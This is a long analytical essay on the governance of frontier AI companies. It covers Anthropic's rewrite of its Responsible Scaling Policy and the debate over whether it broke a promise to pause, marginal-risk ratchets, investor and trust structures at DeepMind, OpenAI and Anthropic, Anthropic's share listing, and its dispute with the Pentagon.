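Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic and has given the fullest defence of it. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began to push for the change the following month. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and some critics pointed to his financial interest in the company, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but does not refute them.

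Karnofsky says he never expected these policies to bring about a long voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks the old RSP was good at creating that urgency when its goals were hard but achievable. The safeguards against misuse for weapons needed help from teams across the company, and he doubts Anthropic would have made them so strong without a public target.

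He thinks the old policy had a more mixed effect on security. It may have led staff to focus on preventing theft of the weights and neglect more routine protections. The 18,000 security issues that Anthropic later found in its internal systems are consistent with this worry.

People inside Anthropic understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at the next levels. The company's leaders thought models might reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

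He also argues that the promise distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a line, it would have to stop, so everyone involved had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

The effect could be large. If declaring a threshold crossed requires a pause, and managers regard a needless pause as nine times as bad as overlooking a real danger, they should declare it crossed only when they are more than 90 per cent sure. If a declaration requires only more reporting, and they regard a needless one as a quarter as bad as overlooking a danger, they should make it whenever they are more than 20 per cent sure.

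Anthropic's conduct in November fits this argument, since it declared the threshold crossed after crossing it no longer required a pause. Its legal duty not to mislead investors may also have been a motive, because it was about to list its shares.

But Anthropic could instead have dealt with the distortion by keeping the pause and letting an independent body decide when it applied. That body might have acted months earlier, since METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it said that no well-established organisations could do such reviews. That excuse was weaker by October, when METR's staff moved in, than it had been in February.

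Karnofsky's other main argument is that a pause by one company would probably fail. He describes a long period when a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its model would help novices make weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high.

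He thinks that if Anthropic had stopped at that point, it would have looked alarmist, and rivals would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a company that is winning is best placed to propose that everyone stop, much as a chess player who is ahead can most credibly offer a draw.

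This argument is strong against an automatic pause of several years but weaker against a short one, since OpenAI lost several weeks of training in 2026 and remained among the leading developers. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for up to, say, three months while outsiders examined the evidence. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone might be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

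### Williams and Freund on the change

Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the default has changed. The old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two sound alike, but when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, the old default keeps the stronger safeguards in place.

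They compare the rewrite with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and later used the exception, but it would then have been tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They doubt that it would ever have paused, and they prefer that it drop the promise openly and offer more transparency.

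The temptation they describe remains, however. Under the new policy, Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that its marginal risk is low, although it needs more people's approval in the most important cases.

They also criticize Anthropic for still setting its own goals, grading its own progress and deciding what to redact. They say it could, with little sacrifice, have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board to approve releases above a certain level of capability. If only collective action can solve the problem, they add, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had. The narrow federal bill that Anthropic circulated that autumn supports this last criticism, though Amodei's November principles partly address it.

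### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people who had followed the old policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. One critic said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He said they had contrasted it with the vaguer assurances about staying behind the frontier and told him to hold Anthropic to it. Another critic said people had relied on the promise when choosing careers.

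Defenders reply that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had said so. The policy had also included an exception from the beginning in case rivals acted recklessly. Karnofsky says that he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He denies that Anthropic could revise the policy on a whim, saying that this revision took him a year.

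The critics answer that people expected Anthropic to change details of the policy, such as its tests and safeguards, but not to remove its central promise. They say that if the leadership can drop a promise to pause whenever it disagrees with pausing, Anthropic should have called it a statement of current intentions.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that if you deliberately assure someone that you will do something, knowing that they want the assurance, you must do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. He also argues for a weaker duty to take reasonable steps to protect people from losses when you have led them to form false expectations.

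There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic failed in the weaker duty. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and Williams and Freund say it failed to correct that impression. Whether Anthropic broke a promise in the stronger sense depends partly on what employees said in private, which outsiders cannot check. It also depends on whether the collective action problem is a special justification. Anthropic's admission that the problem had not yet arisen counts against that.

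Recruits have the strongest complaint, if they can show that they joined because of the promise. The case that policymakers relied on it is weaker. Anthropic's framework influenced laws in California, New York and Europe, but California's law, for example, requires companies to publish frameworks, not to pause. A less direct loss may have been the chance to campaign for limits on training. One critic thinks most of the AI safety field's talent and money went into dangerous-capability tests and conditional promises instead. Others dispute that estimate, and nobody knows whether such a campaign would have succeeded.

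According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the rewrite among the Anthropic actions that troubled him. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety or on principle, including delaying Mythos, setting very strict filters on biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were large.

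The company's past sacrifices are a reason to trust its judgement, but they do not replace a promise to pause. People wanted that promise because it would have protected them even if the company's judgement turned out to be bad or new leaders took over.

### The ratchet

Judging models by their marginal risk can also let the accepted risk grow even if every company keeps its word. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 per cent chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. A second developer accepts 10 per cent more risk than the first, or 1.1 per cent, because the difference seems small. A third takes the second as its standard and accepts 1.21 per cent. After five such increases the accepted risk is about 1.61 per cent, and after 25 it is nearly 11 per cent.

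No company in this sequence looks reckless beside its nearest competitor. The largest of the first five steps adds only 0.15 percentage points, much as each of Glover's bandits takes only one bean from each bowl. But each company is comparing itself with a standard that has already fallen.

The comparison also leaves out how the risks add up. If the six developers' risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 7.5 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent if all six had stayed at 1 per cent. The last developer's model adds nearly all of its own 1.61 per cent to the total, unless people use it in place of a more dangerous one.

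There is no direct evidence that accepted risk has risen in this way. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models was low, and METR agreed about catastrophic risk from automated research. Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns its own models, including a claim that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. But the written policies have moved in the direction the objection predicts. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own clauses in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the latest change as an excuse to weaken their promises without becoming more transparent.

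OpenAI's rule would stop the simplest form of the ratchet, in which each company accepts 10 per cent more risk than the rival it is responding to, because the rule requires each company to stay more protective than that rival. But one reckless company not bound by the rule could still lead the others to accept more risk. If it raised its risk from 1 to 3 per cent, the others could move to just under 3 per cent, provided they could argue that this added no meaningful risk.

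Anthropic has no such rule, but several parts of its policy could slow a ratchet:

- It must say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.
- It must keep its ASL-3 protections, which sets a minimum for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.
- Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, and the LTBT can ask for a review at any time.
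- The board and the LTBT can refuse to approve a decision in which marginal risk plays a major role.

Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk would expose a gradual rise if the company published comparable figures each time, but the policy does not require figures. Reviewers can object but cannot stop a model. Of these safeguards, only the ASL-3 minimum lets anyone block a decision because the risk has gradually risen, and it does not cover loss of control or automated research.

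The approval rule has weaknesses too. The policy does not define "a major role", and the executives who want to go ahead oversee the report on how much the comparison mattered. They could present each 10 per cent step as a minor consideration. The LTBT must approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, but the board could change this rule after only consulting the LTBT.

A fixed baseline would work better. If the board and the LTBT had to approve any decision that took the estimated risk more than 15 per cent above its 2026 level, a series of five 10 per cent increases would need their approval at the second, which brings the total rise to 21 per cent. A ceiling on absolute risk would be stricter still, because no competitor's behaviour could raise it. Both rules would need much better estimates than anyone has now, because a 10 per cent rise is far too small for methods such as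 Anthropic's trial to detect.

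## Effects on ownership, boards and staff

A ceiling on absolute risk would also need people willing to enforce it when doing so cost them money. Premise 5 assumes that a developer has such people, and competing can make this less likely in four ways:

- Frontier training costs more than founders or donors can pay, so the developer has to raise outside capital.
- Investors gain legal rights, and they expect a return even when they have no vote.
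- Staff own shares that lose value if the company falls behind, and a company in a hurry hires people who like to work fast.
- Each compromise makes the next one easier to defend, because the company has already accepted something similar.

A developer can resist these pressures because its rules require it to or because its current leaders choose to, but only the rules still help if those leaders leave or change their minds.

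### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, because they needed money and computing power. They made Google agree that nobody would use their technology for weapons and that an ethics board would oversee it, but the board reportedly met only once.

The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. The Journal reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

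DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An independent DeepMind would have needed other funding, because Google had no commercial reason to pay for research it no longer controlled.

The ban on weapons work lasted longer than the ethics board. Google extended it to the whole company in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to Time. Google instead removed the pledge on weapons from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but Google could have dropped the pledge even if he had objected.

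### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI tried to raise capital without giving investors control. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but donors gave only about $135 million in its early years. In December 2018 Elon Musk, who had already left the board, emailed his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the full legal control of its nonprofit's directors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. The limit was generous, since an investor who put in $1 billion could still make $100 billion, but OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

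On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. No investor had a seat on the board, and the directors' duty was to the mission. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

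Microsoft and OpenAI's staff both had financial reasons to want Sam Altman back. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and ran the computers OpenAI depended on. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. But the directors had explained their decision badly, so even employees who didn't care about the share sale could have thought them unfit to run the company.

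A law firm that reviewed the dismissal found in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused it, not concern about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence that profit motives overrode safety concerns, but much better evidence that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if he can take the staff and the main investor with him.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left the company two months after the review. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised their team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but former staff said the team never received it. Vox reported the same month that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. An employee who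 wanted to warn the public might therefore have had to give up most of their wealth. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the threat.

### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

Investors later gained more direct leverage. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. Another investor, SoftBank, could reduce a much larger investment if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. The plan OpenAI announced would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but the company dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

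The restructuring that October removed the limits on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 per cent of the company and the power to appoint its board, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release.

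These terms bind OpenAI more firmly than its own promises do, because state officials can enforce them. But someone inside the company still has to decide that a release is unsafe. A critic named Fried told Fortune (2026) that the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. Altman chose the current board, and nearly all the Foundation directors who would have to overrule the company also sit on its board.

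### Anthropic's investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about extinction from AI, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That was about 650 times as much, and more than any group of investors chosen for their concern about safety could have supplied.

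Amazon and Google provided much of the money in between. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it only if Anthropic meets milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investors' guide. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, with no votes or board seats. Anthropic has mostly kept such investors from voting, but they also sell it computing power, so they can influence it without a vote.

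Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It will also pay about $3.1 billion a month to Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, so a company founded to make the race safer is helping to finance a competitor. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel. Other counts are nearer $800 billion.

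Fixed payments make slowing down more expensive, because Anthropic owes them whether or not it is training a model. If it left the SpaceXAI computers idle for three months, it would waste about $9.3 billion. But it had about $131 billion before the listing and received another $79 billion from it, so the wasted payments would use less than 5 per cent of its cash. It could also use the computers to serve customers during a pause. Anthropic can afford to pause for several months, and it would lose more from customers leaving for a better model than from idle computers.

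Anthropic's position on Gulf money shows how one compromise can lead to another. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares, and CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A fund owned by Abu Dhabi bought the largest portion. Later that year, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

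In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that it would be hard to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. He admitted that the hope of more money later could give these investors some soft power. He proposed accepting only money that came without conditions. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX invested in February 2026.

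There is no public evidence that either investor has changed a decision about safety. But Amodei's reason for taking the money was that Anthropic had to keep up, which would justify almost any source of funds as training becomes more expensive.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted more than this because the law permits directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so a person harmed by one of Anthropic's models has no such right. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least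 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The LTBT is meant to fill this gap by choosing directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust initially elected one of five directors and would gain a majority as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. The trust also gets advance notice of some important board decisions. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

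The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, and they had lost that majority by early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats at that point, four of them belonging to the trust. One of those four was vacant, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted him and the other two. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the vacant seat.

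Critics have long doubted that the trust could defy investors. According to AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. This worry may have come partly from ordinary provisions of Delaware law that let shareholders sue trustees who break the trust's rules. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

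### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out a new division of power.

| Who holds the shares | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The LTBT (Class T) | Elect and remove a majority of the board | Vote on most other shareholder matters |
| The seven co-founders together (Class F) | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Elect the trust's directors |
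| Other employees (Class E) | Vote on a few specified matters | Vote on general matters with these shares |
| The public (Class A) | Cast one vote per share | Outvote the founders on general matters |
| Strategic business partners, primarily (Class N) | Share in profits and growth | Vote, except where the law requires it |

Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's filing and finds no founders' share in the first. Anthropic added the share in a later draft, with no expiry date. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Amodei cannot decide alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

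Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one director. The founders can now elect every director the trust doesn't, so investors who want faster releases cannot replace the board, however many shares they buy. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The new structure therefore protects Anthropic's mission well against outside shareholders but much less well against its own leaders, who premise 5 assumes will be careful under pressure.

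NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to act through the directors it elects, since a majority of a company's board can normally replace the chief executive. OpenAI's directors also had that power. If Anthropic's staff left with Amodei, its board would face the same choice that OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

Because the trust controls the board, the stock exchange also exempts Anthropic from some rules, including one that requires independent directors to handle board nominations. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI*.

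### Mission and profit in the prospectus

Anthropic tells investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. The warning helps protect directors who put safety first, because shareholders who sue will have trouble claiming they weren't told. It does not require directors to put safety first. Anthropic also writes that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

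Google used similar language in its 2004 prospectus, which included the motto "Don't Be Evil", but the motto had no legal force. Anthropic's purpose has some legal force, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites experts who think the filing leaves the company wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit.

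Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will host embedded evaluators but will not slow the frontier unless the whole industry does. He also finds that the business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. If so, Anthropic's shareholders have paid for the activity Amodei most wants to slow. Five weeks later, Anthropic did accept a short waiting period on its own. The filing may therefore understate what its leaders are willing to do, since a company has legal reasons not to promise investors sacrifices it might never make.

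newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* notes that Anthropic lists drifting from its mission among its own business risks. It gives competition, senior departures and rapid growth as possible causes, which are close to the pressures critics describe.

On the day of the listing, 19 November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and releases. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the money made this easier. The money lets Anthropic survive a delay, but shareholders can now use the daily share price to estimate what a delay costs.

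### Staff and their shares

The founders have the most at stake. Each held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would leave each with about $4 billion. If a pause cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, $1.6 billion of which would have gone to charity. The pledge weakens the selfish reason to race, but a founder who has plans for the money can still feel that a pause takes money from good causes.

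Ordinary employees' interests matter too, because a company cannot easily pause if its staff want to continue. Employees who own shares benefit financially when the company grows, and the mix of views among staff changes as people join and leave. Suppose half of the employees are unusually worried about speed. If 20 per cent of them leave each year and only 5 per cent of the others do, the worried half will be about 37 per cent of the remaining staff after three years, even if no one changes their mind. New employees will shift the balance further if the company mainly hires people to build models quickly.

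Jacob Coxon's resignation fits this pattern, though one case is little evidence of how often it happens. Many employees also joined Anthropic because of its safety work, and its founders are still there, whereas most of OpenAI's have left. Staff who worry about safety can push a company towards caution, as Google's employees did over Project Maven. That protest worked in 2018, when Google badly needed their skills and the contract was small, but the DeepMind letter of 2024 did not work.

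### Samin's case against relying on Anthropic

In late 2025, Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long case against trusting Anthropic. He argued that its leaders had repeatedly reassured supporters and later acted differently. He named two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, who believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. He also argued that the company had weakened its safety policy and had tried to weaken regulation while publicly supporting it.

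He argued that formal rules would not stop leaders who felt they had to keep up. He doubted that the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei, because an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent it. He found no sign that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust had put on the board, cared much about catastrophic risk. People familiar with the leaders' thinking told him that the wording of the safety policy had little to do with the leaders' actual decisions. He also believed that Amazon had influenced what Anthropic asked for in California's SB 1047.

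Samin also objected to Anthropic's treatment of departing staff. Some severance agreements had barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. In July 2024, after the scandal over OpenAI's agreements, Anthropic said it would not enforce those terms. Samin disputed a co-founder's claim that the terms had been unclear.

Defenders can answer several of these points. Nobody has produced a public promise to stay behind the frontier. Hastings has run a large listed company and can question a chief executive without being an expert on AI risk. Anthropic could have had its own reasons for the changes it wanted in SB 1047. Samin's sources on the safety policy were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what they said. The listing also made public much of the voting structure he had criticised as opaque.

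But the listing supports his main conclusion about governance, because Anthropic used it to give its founders more formal power. The company's voluntary delays in 2026 also fit his account, since no rule required them. His evidence about the leaders' motives is weaker, because people who sincerely want to reduce the risk might also make vague promises and later revise them after misjudging the race. For someone deciding whether to rely on a promise, though, whether anybody can enforce it matters more than whether the person who made it was insincere or mistaken.

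Samin also expected the leaders to give in under real pressure. A few months later, the American government put heavy pressure on them.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

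On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei until that Friday evening to agree. Officials threatened to force Anthropic to comply under a law meant for emergencies or to label it a "supply chain risk", a designation normally used for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. The next day Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

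The contract was worth little to Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year. The designation was a much greater danger because it could make defence contractors and other customers drop Claude. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among its risks in October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

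The commercial damage was smaller than Anthropic had feared. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The refusal also brought Anthropic new users and admirers, including hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI who signed a letter supporting the same limits. Amodei could not have counted on this when he refused, with a hostile government threatening his company. His refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will accept a serious risk to the business for a principle.

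Anthropic's refusal to drop the two limits is less direct evidence of how it would act on catastrophic risk. The limits concerned how a customer used Claude, and Anthropic could keep them without training or releasing anything more slowly. Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. In the same week, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment that might have taken it out of the race.

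Anthropic's structure made Amodei's refusal easier, because investors had no practical way to remove him for it. But neither the trust nor the public benefit purpose obliged him to defend the limits, which were in the company's own usage terms. If he had accepted the Pentagon's wording, the directors could have argued that national defence also served humanity.

Anthropic's sacrifice may have improved the terms of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, but it did not keep the military from getting a frontier model, which OpenAI supplied within hours. OpenAI said its agreement contained the same two limits, but it accepted the "lawful purposes" wording and relied partly on existing law and technical controls. After criticism, it added clearer language against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

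### Other revenue given up

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they are based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so it gave up a few per cent of its sales. Anthropic wants Washington to restrict Chinese competitors, so the policy also suits its interests, but it lost the sales immediately and any political benefit was uncertain.

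Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, Anthropic held back the first Claude and later Mythos, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. These cases are counterexamples to the simplest version of the criticism, that competition always makes developers choose money. But each developer gave up only a contract, a group of customers or some months of sales, and remained at or near the frontier. None has yet given up that position for safety, which a serious warning about its own models might require.

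### After the founders

Much of the reassurance in Anthropic's record comes from its seven founders, who will not run the company forever. According to the news site Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back their special share without payment. The trust would still elect a majority of the board, and public shareholders would elect the other directors. The Standard reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace them quickly.

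Fried argues that people should judge such arrangements over decades and imagine less congenial successors. His example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 under a contract that made an independent board responsible for protecting the company's social mission. Unilever and the board later fought in court over the board's powers, and one of the founders resigned in 2025, saying that Unilever had silenced the company.

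Anthropic's trust would be in a stronger position than that board because it elects most of the company's directors. It would still need trustees who could recognise a dangerous model and would accept large losses to stop it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, the trustee best known for technical work on AI safety, left in 2024 to join the government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees can appoint more people with that background whenever a seat is free, and could do so while the founders are still there.
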